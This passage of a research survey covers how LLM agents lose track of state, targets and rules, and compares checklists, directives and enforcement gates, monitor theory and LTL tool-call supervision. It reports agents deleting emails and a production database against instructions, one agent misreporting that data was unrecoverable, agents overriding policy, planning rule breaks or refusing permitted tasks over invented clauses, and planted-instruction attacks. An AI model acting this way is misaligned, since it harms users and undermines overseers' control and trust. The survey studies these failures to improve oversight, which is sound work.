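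DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions about earlier conversations, even though the prompt contained all the evidence. Model judges from two families agreed that 16 of the 36 failures (44 percent) were drift. That share is probably too high, since human annotators assigned the label less often than the model judges did. The sample is also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 60 percent.

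State drift covers two of the four causes. In one case, a user had three aquariums, but the model counted two because it overlooked a small one the user had mentioned once. No outdated version of the fact was involved. The judges often agreed that a failure was drift, but hardly ever agreed on why the model had used the wrong value.

Fan and colleagues therefore built StateMemBench, a set of 234 artificial conversations whose mechanism the researchers know in advance. For each question, a program computes the correct answer and a "trap" answer, which a reader would give after making a particular mistake, such as relying on a value that has since changed. With the full history in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9 percent of questions correctly and gave the trap answer to 64.0 percent.

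These conversations were only about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long, so this kind of failure doesn't require a long context. But the traps target simple strategies and the models ran without written reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues did test reasoning on 50 of the earlier questions. Accuracy was 84 percent without it and 76 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

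### Losing track of the chosen account

A commitment can also be about which item to act on. A user may ask an agent to find the customer-facing meeting among four called "Weekly Sync", then say "cancel it" several steps later. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies cases in which the agent starts with the right meeting, account or document and later acts on a different one.

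In a test of eight models on short office tasks, 18 percent of the runs that began correctly later switched to a wrong target. In tasks with at least three scored actions, the error rate rose from 3 percent in the first two actions to 28 percent in the third. Part of this rise may come from harder instructions, because in some tasks the last action concerns a different target, such as the account's owner.

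Forcing the agent to keep its first choice eliminated the switches. But when the researchers planted a wrong choice at the start, this rule increased wrong actions from 907 to 2,746. Having a second model reread the original request before each action worked better, reducing wrong actions to 189. But the agents then asked 2,056 unnecessary questions instead of 743, and the share of tasks they completed correctly fell from 29 to 25 percent.

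The tasks had only three to eight steps and used invented data. Suresh Babu and Indukuri say their measure can't distinguish forgetting the target from choosing it afresh. But the prompts included the agent's choices at all completed steps, so missing text is an unlikely cause.

### When another goal comes first

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied agents that had a rule in their context and a reason to break it. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each did 12 coding tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In half the experiments, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The researchers ran each experiment ten times per model.

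One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated login check, while the comments urged it to be secure. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke this rule in every run. It drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments urged it to save time. A separate model checked for violations that the agent had openly planned, and found them in no runs at the first task and in every run by the ninth, so GPT-5 mini had evidently not forgotten the rule.

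Comparing runs with and without comments helps separate this cause from simple failure to follow an instruction. Another rule required the agents to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. GPT-5 mini and Grok broke it more often as the session went on, even without comments against it, but the judging model did not classify these violations as planned. Saebo and colleagues suggest that they may be failures of ability.

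Most of the planned violations made the code safer, against the operator's decision. In one experiment, however, Grok made the code less safe. After reading comments about the usefulness of personal data, it exported the data without anonymizing it.

Some comments also resembled new orders, including one presented as a mandatory notice that took effect immediately. An agent that obeyed it might have believed the earlier rule no longer applied, so it is not always clear whether an agent preferred another goal or used the wrong version of the rule. The study covers only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small codebases with somewhat contrived rules.

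### Two incidents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on Willison's weblog. It began deleting emails anyway. Yue said that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

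This account supports the idea that missing text caused the failure, and Wang and colleagues reproduced a similar failure in their inbox experiment. But the evidence from this incident is Yue's own explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports that she wasn't sure she had removed every instruction telling the agent to be proactive. A leftover instruction would have given it a competing goal. Compaction doesn't easily explain why the agent continued after Yue wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", since that message was new. The agent may have ignored it, or the software may not have passed it to the model while commands were still running.

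In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze. SFist (2025) reports that the user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to always show proposed changes first. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, it also acknowledged that Lemkin did not allow database changes without permission.

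That acknowledgement makes it less likely that the rule was missing from the context, but Lemkin's complaints may have put it back there. The agent may have failed to use a rule that was in its context, or it may have overridden the rule for another goal. Its use of the word "panicked" doesn't show which happened. The agent's statements were unreliable anyway, because it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and Fortune (2025) reports that he then did. Narrowing down the cause would require the text the model received just before the deletion, and reruns with parts of that text changed.

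Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, whether or not the agent keeps track of the freeze.

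## Is it enough to show the agent its own record?

Showing an agent an exact record on every turn prevents some broken commitments, but agents often act against a record they have just read. To measure how often, Zhang and colleagues gave one model the same tasks and varied only how strongly the record influenced it. Without written reasoning, the model finished 38 percent of tasks error-free when it had only the conversation, 55 percent when it also saw an accurate checklist, and 98 percent when software told it what to do and blocked actions that contradicted the record. Written reasoning closed much of this gap. In a different test, where the software had to interpret free text, blocking actions did more harm than good.

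### Turning a conversation into a record

In the main test, the agent manages a procurement project of up to 18 steps, such as choosing a vendor or getting an insurance certificate. The user's opening brief lists the steps and their prerequisites. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes brings up finished work.

A task-state machine holds the status of each step. A step is "cancelled" if the user has cancelled it and "done" if a valid receipt for it exists. Otherwise, it is "blocked" if a prerequisite is missing and "to do" if none is. The agent should carry out a requested "to do" step exactly once and repeat a finished step only if the user explicitly orders it.

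To carry out a step, the agent writes a receipt, which is a line with the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message. The code appears only in the brief and proves that the agent chose the right step. The number is new in each message, so it proves that the agent isn't just repeating an old receipt.

The software also has to identify which step a message is about. A component called the matcher does this with a separate call to the same model, which names the step and determines whether the user has ordered a repeat. For example, it must match "delivery insurance paperwork" to the step "obtain the insurance certificate". With the test's standard wording, the matcher chose the right step on at least 99.7 percent of turns.

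### Four ways to use the same record

The table gives results for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, on 128 ten-step projects. A project fails if the model makes a single mistake.

| Condition | What the agent gets | Projects without an error | Without counting lines quoted in refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| raw transcript | the brief and the conversation | 38% | 50% |
| checklist | also the exact status of every step | 55% | 79% |
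| directive | one instruction per turn, such as "already DONE, do not redo" | 84% | 90% |
| enforcement gate | the same instruction, and software rejects bookings that contradict the record | 98% | 98% |

The repeated booking described at the start of the report comes from this test. The agent obtained an insurance certificate on turn 15 under work order W1941. On turn 20 the user asked it to sort out the insurance paperwork and gave a new number, W7375, but did not ask for a repeat booking. The brief told the agent to confirm finished steps without booking them again. The agent booked the certificate a second time when it had only the transcript, and also when it had the checklist. With the directive, it answered that the work was complete under W1941 and booked nothing. In the enforcement condition it also cited the old work order, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

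The last column of the table matters because agents sometimes wrote a booking line while declining to act, and the main score counts that as a booking. If those lines aren't counted, the checklist does much better, and the difference between directives and enforcement is no longer statistically significant. So some of the checklist's failures come from how the agent formatted its response. But Zhang and colleagues also ran the test with real tool calls, where quoting a booking line can't trigger a booking, and the success rates were similar, at 34, 62, 96 and 98 percent.

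We can learn little about the agent from its 98 percent score. A script with no memory that books whatever the user mentions would score 99 percent with the same gate, because the software rejects every booking the script should not have made.

### Why an accurate checklist fails

To find out what the model relied on, the researchers replayed 248 turns in which the user mentioned a finished step, changing one part of the text at a time. Qwen3-235B booked the step again in 21 percent of replies when it had only the transcript, 10 percent with the checklist and 1 percent with the directive. When they deleted the agent's earlier reply containing the booking line, the rate rose to 79 percent. Rewriting that reply as ordinary prose raised the rate to 36 percent.

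The model evidently relied on its own booking line as evidence that a step was finished. In most of the repeated bookings, the reply never mentioned that the step was done. The model checked the prerequisites, found them complete and booked the step again, as if the message were a new order. In Serval's counting task, by contrast, an exact reminder was enough because the model only had to continue from it.

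Where the record appears also matters. In these replays, moving the checklist to the system prompt removed its benefit, and moving the directive there raised the error rate from 1 to 9 percent.

### Why did the agent's own ledger do better?

In the self-ledger condition, the agent kept its own unchecked record of each step. It still completed 70 percent of ten-step projects without an error, compared with 55 percent with the accurate checklist. On 15-step projects with more prerequisites, it completed 79 percent with its own record and 59 percent with the checklist.

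Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status influences the model's behaviour more strongly than reading one. A test of memory systems fits this. When software added the five most similar earlier exchanges to the transcript word for word, success on ten-step projects rose from 38 to 67 percent. When the memory system Mem0 restated the earlier work in its own words, success was only 43 percent.

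However, the ledger's advantage nearly disappears when booking lines quoted in refusals aren't counted as bookings. The ledger then scores 81 percent against the checklist's 79 on ten-step projects, and 80 against 77 on longer ones. It may mainly have stopped the agent from writing booking lines when it meant to decline. The agent also still repeated work with the ledger, and 44 of its 46 repeated bookings were for steps the ledger already listed as done. On the longer projects, the agent read about 326,000 prompt tokens each with the ledger and 215,000 with the checklist.

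### What reasoning changes

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, its success on ten-step projects was 80 percent with the transcript, 80 with the checklist, 88 with directives and 95 with enforcement. No two neighbouring conditions differed significantly. A developer who can let the model reason on every turn therefore gains much less from enforcement, at least on tasks like these.

This improvement depended on a sentence in the brief saying that each step should be performed only once. With an earlier version that lacked the sentence, the transcript condition reached 29 percent with reasoning, about the same as the 27 percent without it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, solved all 32 projects from the transcript when it had the sentence and reasoned, 16 with reasoning alone, and 11 with the sentence alone. Reasoning helped the models apply the rule, but they could not reliably guess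 it when the brief left it out.

Reasoning also led to some new errors. With the gate in place, Qwen3-235B sometimes declined a permitted step because of a "project terminated" clause it had made up. On five-step projects, the checklist lowered the model's success rate from 77 to 68 percent, largely because the model refused repeats that the user had explicitly ordered.

### Where a gate helps

Zhang and colleagues also used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent's prompt includes the airline's policy, but the booking tools don't check all of it, so a forbidden cancellation goes through. The researchers had the model turn the policy into 16 rules for software to apply. The table covers 100 runs per condition with Qwen3-235B, without reasoning.

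| Condition | Tasks solved | Forbidden changes carried out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| relevant records and rule results shown | 52% | 4 |
| warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| enforcement gate | 54% | 0 |

Showing the agent the relevant records produced nearly all of the improvement in tasks solved. The gate's clear advantage was that it let no forbidden change through. In the warning condition, one customer claimed that a colleague had already approved a cancellation, and the agent overrode the warning "as a goodwill gesture".

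The same gate made almost no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller but newer model, which solved 73.0 percent of tasks without it and 75.5 percent with it. This model attempted a forbidden change in only 7 of 200 runs. Its mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight, which a check against the airline's eligibility rules can't detect.

A gate also needs correct rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from written policies and then checked the rules automatically. One extracted rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, which also blocked the two tools that perform authentication. The automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline tasks. With the remaining rules in force, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent,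 though the agent also made only 116 changes instead of 353.

### Where the gate has to interpret text

PM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and Gabriel (2026), tests whether an agent remembers to act at the right moment. The agent goes about other activities over a simulated week and must notice when a task it was given is due. The cue may be an event in the story, a time on a clock that the agent has to check, or a change elsewhere that it has to look up. Liu and Gabriel compared eight models in eight configurations and found that no strategy was best for all the models.

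Here Zhang and colleagues found that showing the agent its record as a checklist worked best. Their score combines how many due actions the agent took with how many of its actions were due. For Qwen3-235B, the score was 0.67 with the transcript, 0.77 with the checklist and between 0.70 and 0.72 with directives or a gate. For Qwen3.6-35B, the checklist raised the score from 0.63 to 0.72, while a gate that relied on the matcher's judgement lowered it to 0.55. That gate refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due.

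The record could show that a task was unfinished, but the matcher had to decide from the story whether the task's cue had occurred. The smaller model's matcher recognized only 37 percent of the due tasks, and the gate refused the ones it missed. A gate that refused only finished or cancelled tasks did less damage and scored 0.66. These results come from repeated runs of a single simulated week, so they may not hold for other cues and stories.

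Rewording the requests caused similar trouble in the procurement test. When another model rephrased them, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100 to about 98 percent. Success on 15-step projects fell from 92 to 58 percent with directives and from 100 to 78 percent with the gate, but stayed almost the same with the checklist, at 61 percent. Most of the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher assigned to the wrong equipment step. The software then reported that the work was finished or blocked, and the agent followed that report and never placed the order.

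### Typed records of what the tools returned

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) combined a displayed record with a gate in four areas of customer service. After each successful lookup, software copies the result into a typed ledger, where every customer, order or reservation has a fixed place and named fields. The agent sees the ledger before each reply. When the agent proposes a change, hand-written rules compare the change with the ledger and allow it, send it back for revision or block it.

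In one retail task, a customer wanted the $989.70 refund for a returned tablet sent to a credit card. The ledger showed the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The gate rejected the agent's first refund attempt and identified the permitted card. The agent explained this to the customer, who agreed, and the second attempt went through.

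The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without and with LedgerAgent.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 15.0 → 25.0 |
| GLM-5 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 20.0 → 27.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 81.8 → 74.8 | 18.8 → 28.8 |

The telehealth tasks had no gate rules, so the gains there came from the displayed ledger alone, but there were only 20 of these tasks. All three models did worse on telecom. Outdated entries may be part of the reason, because customers can change the records themselves in those tasks and the ledger shows only what the agent last looked up. Uddin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

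Of the failures that remained with LedgerAgent, 70.3 percent were required actions that the agent never took, and 20.4 percent were actions with wrong details. Often the agent looked up the right records, ran into a complication such as a payment restriction, and handed the customer to a human even though a permitted solution existed. Neither the ledger nor the gate can make the agent continue in these cases.

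This design would need changes before it could enforce a budget. The ledger doesn't include a new order until the agent looks it up, and the gate checks each change in a message separately. If the ledger shows 340 dollars spent and the purchasing agent places two 100-dollar orders in one message, each order fits within the 500-dollar limit, but together they bring the total to 540.

### Letting code choose the target

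An agent can also act on the wrong item, as in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiments, where agents switched from one meeting or account to another. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) used ordinary code to track which item the agent was acting on as it played interactive games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model could only propose goals, hypotheses and actions. When it aimed at an object, the code used the coordinates to identify what it had hit, and discarded the receipt if this was the wrong object.

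The measured rate of binding errors was zero, even after Arjmandi removed the display that told the model which object belonged to each goal. This is expected, since code, rather than the model, now determines what an action hit. But the code can also be wrong: an early bug assigned 96 receipts in a single run to the wrong object.

Removing the external store of commitments raised the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan from 0 to 100 percent in the two of three runs where the rate could be measured. This isn't evidence of forgetting, because the agent without the store never saw the plan it was scored against. Software computed that plan in the background, based on what the full system would have done. The result therefore shows that the model didn't arrive at the same plan by itself. The agent also completed no level in any of the 52 runs, with or without these aids, so the experiment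 can't show that they help an agent finish a task.

### Do stronger models still need the support?

Zhang and colleagues argue that weaker forms of support work better with more capable models, while the gate's result depends on whether its state is correct. Their results on 15-step projects fit this argument.

| Condition | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning |
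| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| raw transcript | 32% | 50% | 63% |
| checklist | 36% | 59% | 88% |
| directive | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| enforcement gate | 97% | 98% | 93% |

Directives work better with stronger models because those models obey them more often. When instructed not to carry out a step, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85 percent of the time, Qwen3-235B 95 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro every time. Each project contains five or six such instructions, so even a model that complies 95 percent of the time makes an error in many projects.

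*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that had to find between 10 and 100 different items in software repositories. Some agents ran with a controller that remembered which items they had submitted, removed duplicates and moved them on to unseen search results. With the controller, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 each succeeded on 72 percent of tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 69 or 78 percent, depending on the software running the agent. Without it, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 31 or 17 percent. Preventing the agent from finishing too early was not enough, because it still resubmitted the same items. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex completed many 50-item tasks but only 3 of 9 in each condition when the target was 100.

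The gate's steady score in the procurement test partly reflects how simple the test is, since even a script with no memory does well behind that gate. Airline tasks require more of the agent. In Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), *Reason Less, Verify More*, hand-written gates raised success from 29.6 to 42.0 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 61.2 to 71.6 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes and gained almost as much as the weaker model, although the researchers ran that experiment only once and the 95 percent confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. With LedgerAgent, GPT-5.2 gained 15.5 points and GPT-4.1 gained 12.2.

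Model size also doesn't reliably predict whether a gate is worth adding. In the airline tests, the rules detected forbidden changes in 24 percent of runs by Qwen3-235B, but 3.5 percent by Qwen3.6-35B and 3 percent by the even smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A developer can measure this rate directly by running the rules over recordings of the agent.

To test how much the gate depends on its state, Zhang and colleagues corrupted it by marking unfinished steps as done, marking finished steps as unfinished, or dropping prerequisites. Success fell from 98 to 72 percent with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 41 percent with about two. The agent failed in all 12 projects where the only error was marking an unfinished step as done, usually because it relied on the record and skipped the step. A model that follows instructions more reliably would still fail in this way.

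## Which constraints must be kept outside the model?

Software outside the model should track a rule's state when the model can't see everything the rule depends on, or when even rare mistakes are unacceptable. It should also be able to block actions when a breach would be irreversible, or when the rule must hold whatever the model decides. Most spending caps, contact limits and purchasing freezes meet these conditions. Complexity theory doesn't justify keeping a budget outside the model, however, because a transformer can in theory add one up.

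### Why the TC0 bound doesn't settle it

One argument for external state looks like a proof:

1. To keep a cumulative constraint, an agent must track its state.
2. A transformer's forward pass can solve only problems in TC0.
3. State tracking lies outside TC0.
4. So the agent can't keep the constraint, and software has to do it.

Most of the purchasing agent's rules, including the budget, can be tracked in TC0. The exception is the approval roles that five people swap, which are outside TC0 only if TC0 ≠ NC1.

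The conclusion doesn't follow for the approval roles either, because the agent can write down who holds each role after each swap. This argument also gives developers no reason to move the budget out of the model, although breaking the budget rule is the violation most likely to cost money.

### Four better reasons

One reason to keep a constraint outside the model is that models have been unreliable in tests. Models that can do each addition correctly still get a running total wrong, and some agents overspend even when software shows them the exact balance. But these results are for particular models and may not hold for later ones.

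Compaction is another reason to store state outside the context, though not necessarily to let software refuse actions. A summary can omit the amount spent or the notice of a freeze, and the next pass then lacks that information unless it is also stored somewhere the summary doesn't affect, such as a database.

Some totals never appear in any one context. Suppose an agent has 500 dollars to last a month, and each session starts with an empty context. On Thursday it considers an order for 250 dollars, which is allowed if it spent 200 dollars on Monday but forbidden if it spent 300. Thursday's context is identical in both cases, so the model cannot tell them apart, however capable it is. The same problem arises when several agents draw on one budget at the same time.

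Finally, some rules must hold even when the model would otherwise break them, so software needs to be able to block the action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase, and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule against this in its prompt but attempted the refund anyway. A better record would not have helped, because the model already had the rule.

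All four reasons depend on software being able to determine the state, which is easy from receipts but hard from free text. In PM-Bench, for example, a gate refused actions that were due.

### What a monitor can enforce

An execution monitor is a program that checks each proposed action in a single run of a system and stops the run if the action would break a policy. Schneider worked out the limits of such monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). In his model, a monitor can't use information about future steps or compare the run with other possible runs, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

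It follows that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. Let *P* be the set of permitted runs. *P* is a safety property if every run σ outside *P* has a first part, σ[..*i*], such that

σ[..*i*] followed by τ is outside *P*, for every continuation τ.

A violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. "Never have more than 500 dollars outstanding" is a safety property, but "Spend at most 500 dollars net of refunds by the end of the month" is not if a refund can still bring the total back down. A monitor can enforce the first, stricter rule instead, but it will then block some orders even though later refunds would have brought the total back within the limit.

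Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every action breaks no rule. A gate's safety score therefore means little unless we also know how many tasks the agent completed.

Most gates for agents refuse a call and let the agent try something else, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. He argues that letting monitors choose between the two responses doesn't change which policies they can enforce. Developers also don't need to write one large policy, because running one monitor for the budget and another for the contact limit enforces both rules.

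Preventing information leaks doesn't fit this framework. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then answers "no" to an outsider's question. The answer reveals something about the file if a higher salary would have changed it to "yes", but nothing if the agent would have said "no" whatever the file contained. The monitor observes the same run in both cases, so it can only enforce a cruder rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding all messages after the program has read a file.

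A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties because it doesn't control the event that breaks them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins until enough time has passed, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because it can't prevent time from passing.

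A monitor can usually only observe changes to permissions. For example, it can't stop a manager from revoking Ana's approval role, but it can refuse the orders she approves afterwards.

### Why refusing actions can't fulfil a duty

If an agent must file a receipt after every order, a monitor can block further orders until the agent has filed the receipt for the last one. But if the agent stops working instead, the monitor has no action to block. Schneider gives a similar example in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

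If a duty has no deadline, a monitor can never detect a violation, because the agent could always fulfil the duty later. Such a duty is therefore not a safety property.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor can enforce some non-safety policies if it can insert actions of its own and suppress actions that the program attempts. Such a monitor, called an "edit automaton", can hold back a series of actions while signalling to the program that they succeeded, then release them once the whole series is valid. Databases use the same idea for transactions.

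For example, a company may require a matching entry in its accounts for every order. The monitor holds each order until the entry arrives. The agent may still fail to make the entry, but then the shop never receives the order.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal property", provided that a program can check whether a finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. A policy is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. These properties include every safety property and some duties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

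It leaves out duties that overlap without end. Suppose an agent must answer every question its suppliers send, but a new question always arrives before the agent has answered the previous one. Every question gets an answer, yet at least one is always open, so a monitor that waited until none were open would hold everything back forever.

Many agent actions don't allow this kind of delay. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then supply the reply, as Ligatti and colleagues note, and it can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Holding back an action works best when the agent doesn't need the result immediately. A developer can give a simple duty, such as sending a weekly report, to a scheduler instead of the agent.

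### What kind of memory does a monitor need?

Schneider allowed his monitors to have infinitely many states, but he expected real policies to need only modest storage, which is true of the purchasing agent's rules. The kind of information a monitor keeps can matter more than the amount.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that record only which events have occurred. If *H* is the set of past events and the monitor allows a new event *a*, the next state is *H* ∪ {*a*}. The state therefore does not record the order of events or how many times each one occurred.

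Such a "shallow history" is enough to enforce several real policies. One is the Chinese Wall, under which a consultant who has seen one company's data may not see a competitor's. Another sorts programs by what they do, so that a program that has opened a network connection, for example, counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

Fong proved that these monitors are weaker than Schneider's with a policy that allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, and their beginnings. The monitor stores the same set, {*a*, *b*}, after *ab* and after *ba*. It must allow *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*, so it has to allow both after either one, and it therefore also allows the forbidden sequence *abdc*.

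For the purchasing agent, a shallow history can enforce "write to each person at most once", even for a thousand people, by refusing any message already in the set. It can't enforce a limit of two messages per person, because a second identical message leaves the set unchanged. It can't enforce the freeze either, because after a freeze has begun, ended and begun again, the set contains the same two notices as it did when the freeze was off. Enforcing the freeze takes far less memory than tracking the contacts, but that memory has to hold the latest notice. A developer who gives an agent this kind of history may therefore store a great deal and still omit the state needed to enforce a constraint.

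### From a written rule to a refused call

Several current systems translate rules into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", and *p* U *q* means that *q* eventually becomes true and *p* holds until then.

ContrAgent, a system from Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses this example: the agent must obtain an approval, may not issue refunds before it, and may never refund more than 42 dollars at once. We can write this as

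(¬Call(refund) U Call(approve)) ∧ G(Call(refund) → amount ≤ 42)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". Before each tool call, ordinary code determines whether the call is a refund, whether it is an approval, and whether the amount is at most 42. The software then works out what remains of the rule.

| Proposed call | What remains of the rule | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| look up the order | approval before any refund, and the 42-dollar limit | allow |
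| obtain approval | the 42-dollar limit | allow |
| refund 50 dollars | nothing could satisfy it | refuse |
| refund 40 dollars | the 42-dollar limit | allow |

After the refusal, the software removes the 50-dollar call from its record, so the rule goes back to its previous state. The agent receives a message that identifies the rule and may include an alternative. Because the software keeps only what remains of the rule, checking a call takes no longer after a thousand steps than after ten.

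The rule as written fails if the session ends without an approval, even if the agent never issued a refund. Adding "or no refund ever occurs" would avoid this. The rule also limits each refund separately, so ten refunds of 42 dollars would all go through.

A cumulative limit needs a counter. For example, "at most two transfers" becomes G(count of transfers ≤ 2). The counter sits outside the automaton, which reads only whether the comparison is true, so the automaton stays small. ContrAgent's published list of tests includes counters for calls and tokens but none that adds up an amount field, so a spending cap would need a new counter. Its counters also belong to a single session, so a monthly cap would have to load the current balance from elsewhere at the start of each session.

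### Do these checks work?

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, lets developers write rules about what must come before or after a tool call. A solver checks whether adding a proposed call to the history would break the rules. Rules can also query a database, for instance to find which card paid for an order. On simulated retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5.

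The software rejects every call that breaks an encoded rule, so 100 percent compliance is expected. The slight rise in task completion is more informative. Sonnet completed 75.2 percent of tasks, up from 71.8 percent, and GPT-5 completed 70.6 percent, up from 66.1 percent. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task the agent completed by breaking a rule.

ContrAgent's main test compared a gate with other ways of getting an agent to follow a procedure. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare.

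| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt prevented most violations but made the agent refuse permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18 percent of permitted tasks. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while the gate still blocked 98 percent. But the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks behind the gate, 68 percent on average.

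These figures depend on having the right rules. ContrAgent's rules detected about 75 percent of the violations in 5,435 recorded runs where various models had broken a procedure. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software.

The system also had mixed success against attackers who plant instructions in emails or search results. In replays of recorded attacks on GPT-4o, rules written without knowledge of the attacks would have lowered the attackers' success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 percent. Across the 22 models tested, 82 percent of the missed attacks involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent or changed its written answer, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

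How the software responds to a violation also affects compliance. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model in each condition. In one condition, the software blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models, and agents rarely repeated a blocked call. In another condition, the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Four of the seven models had their worst compliance in this condition, because the agent had no chance to recover.

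Letting a repeated call through is reasonable for a procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that a limit holds, because an agent can exceed its budget by repeating the call. AgentLTL also leaves duties out of its live checks and scores them after the run ends, as the theory would suggest.

### Can another language model be the monitor?

A developer might ask a second model to read the trajectory and report violations. If this monitor answers in one pass, it is subject to the same TC0 bound as the agent. Like the agent, it can get around the bound by writing out its steps, but this takes more computation and introduces the same kinds of errors.

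Language-model monitors also fail on rules the bound doesn't cover. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) asked models whether one event occurred at some point after another. A very shallow circuit can check this, but smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two events, and eventually did little better than guessing. Frontier models handled this rule well at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell with distance when the rule was more complicated.

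In a related test on logs from simulated tasks, giving the judges a correct list of what was true at each step didn't reliably help. This suggests the judges had trouble relating events over time, not just recognizing them.

In TRAC, a system built by Alamdari and colleagues, a language model labels each event and a temporal formula keeps track of the rule. If the labels are perfect, TRAC reports a violation only when no continuation of the run could avoid it. With labels from a language model, small models using TRAC detected violations more accurately than the largest models did without it. The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the correct answers came from running TRAC with perfect labels.

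TRAC can also act before a violation occurs. It samples possible next steps, estimates the risk of breaking a rule within three steps, and then intervenes, for example by adding a reminder to the prompt of the part of the rule that still applies. At least one kind of intervention reduced violations for every model in every environment. Because these interventions reduce violations but don't eliminate them, a spending cap would still need software that rejects any order over the limit.

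A learned monitor may be the best available option for rules that no formula can express. Wen and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to label trajectories as compliant or not. Without this training, models with about 70 billion parameters were more than 88 percent accurate, while small models were 61 to 69 percent accurate. The trajectories averaged only 9.3 actions, so we can't tell from these results how well such monitors work over hundreds of steps. When people relabelled a sample, they agreed with 89.8 percent of the original labels, so the right answer under these rules is sometimes disputable.

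### A test for each rule

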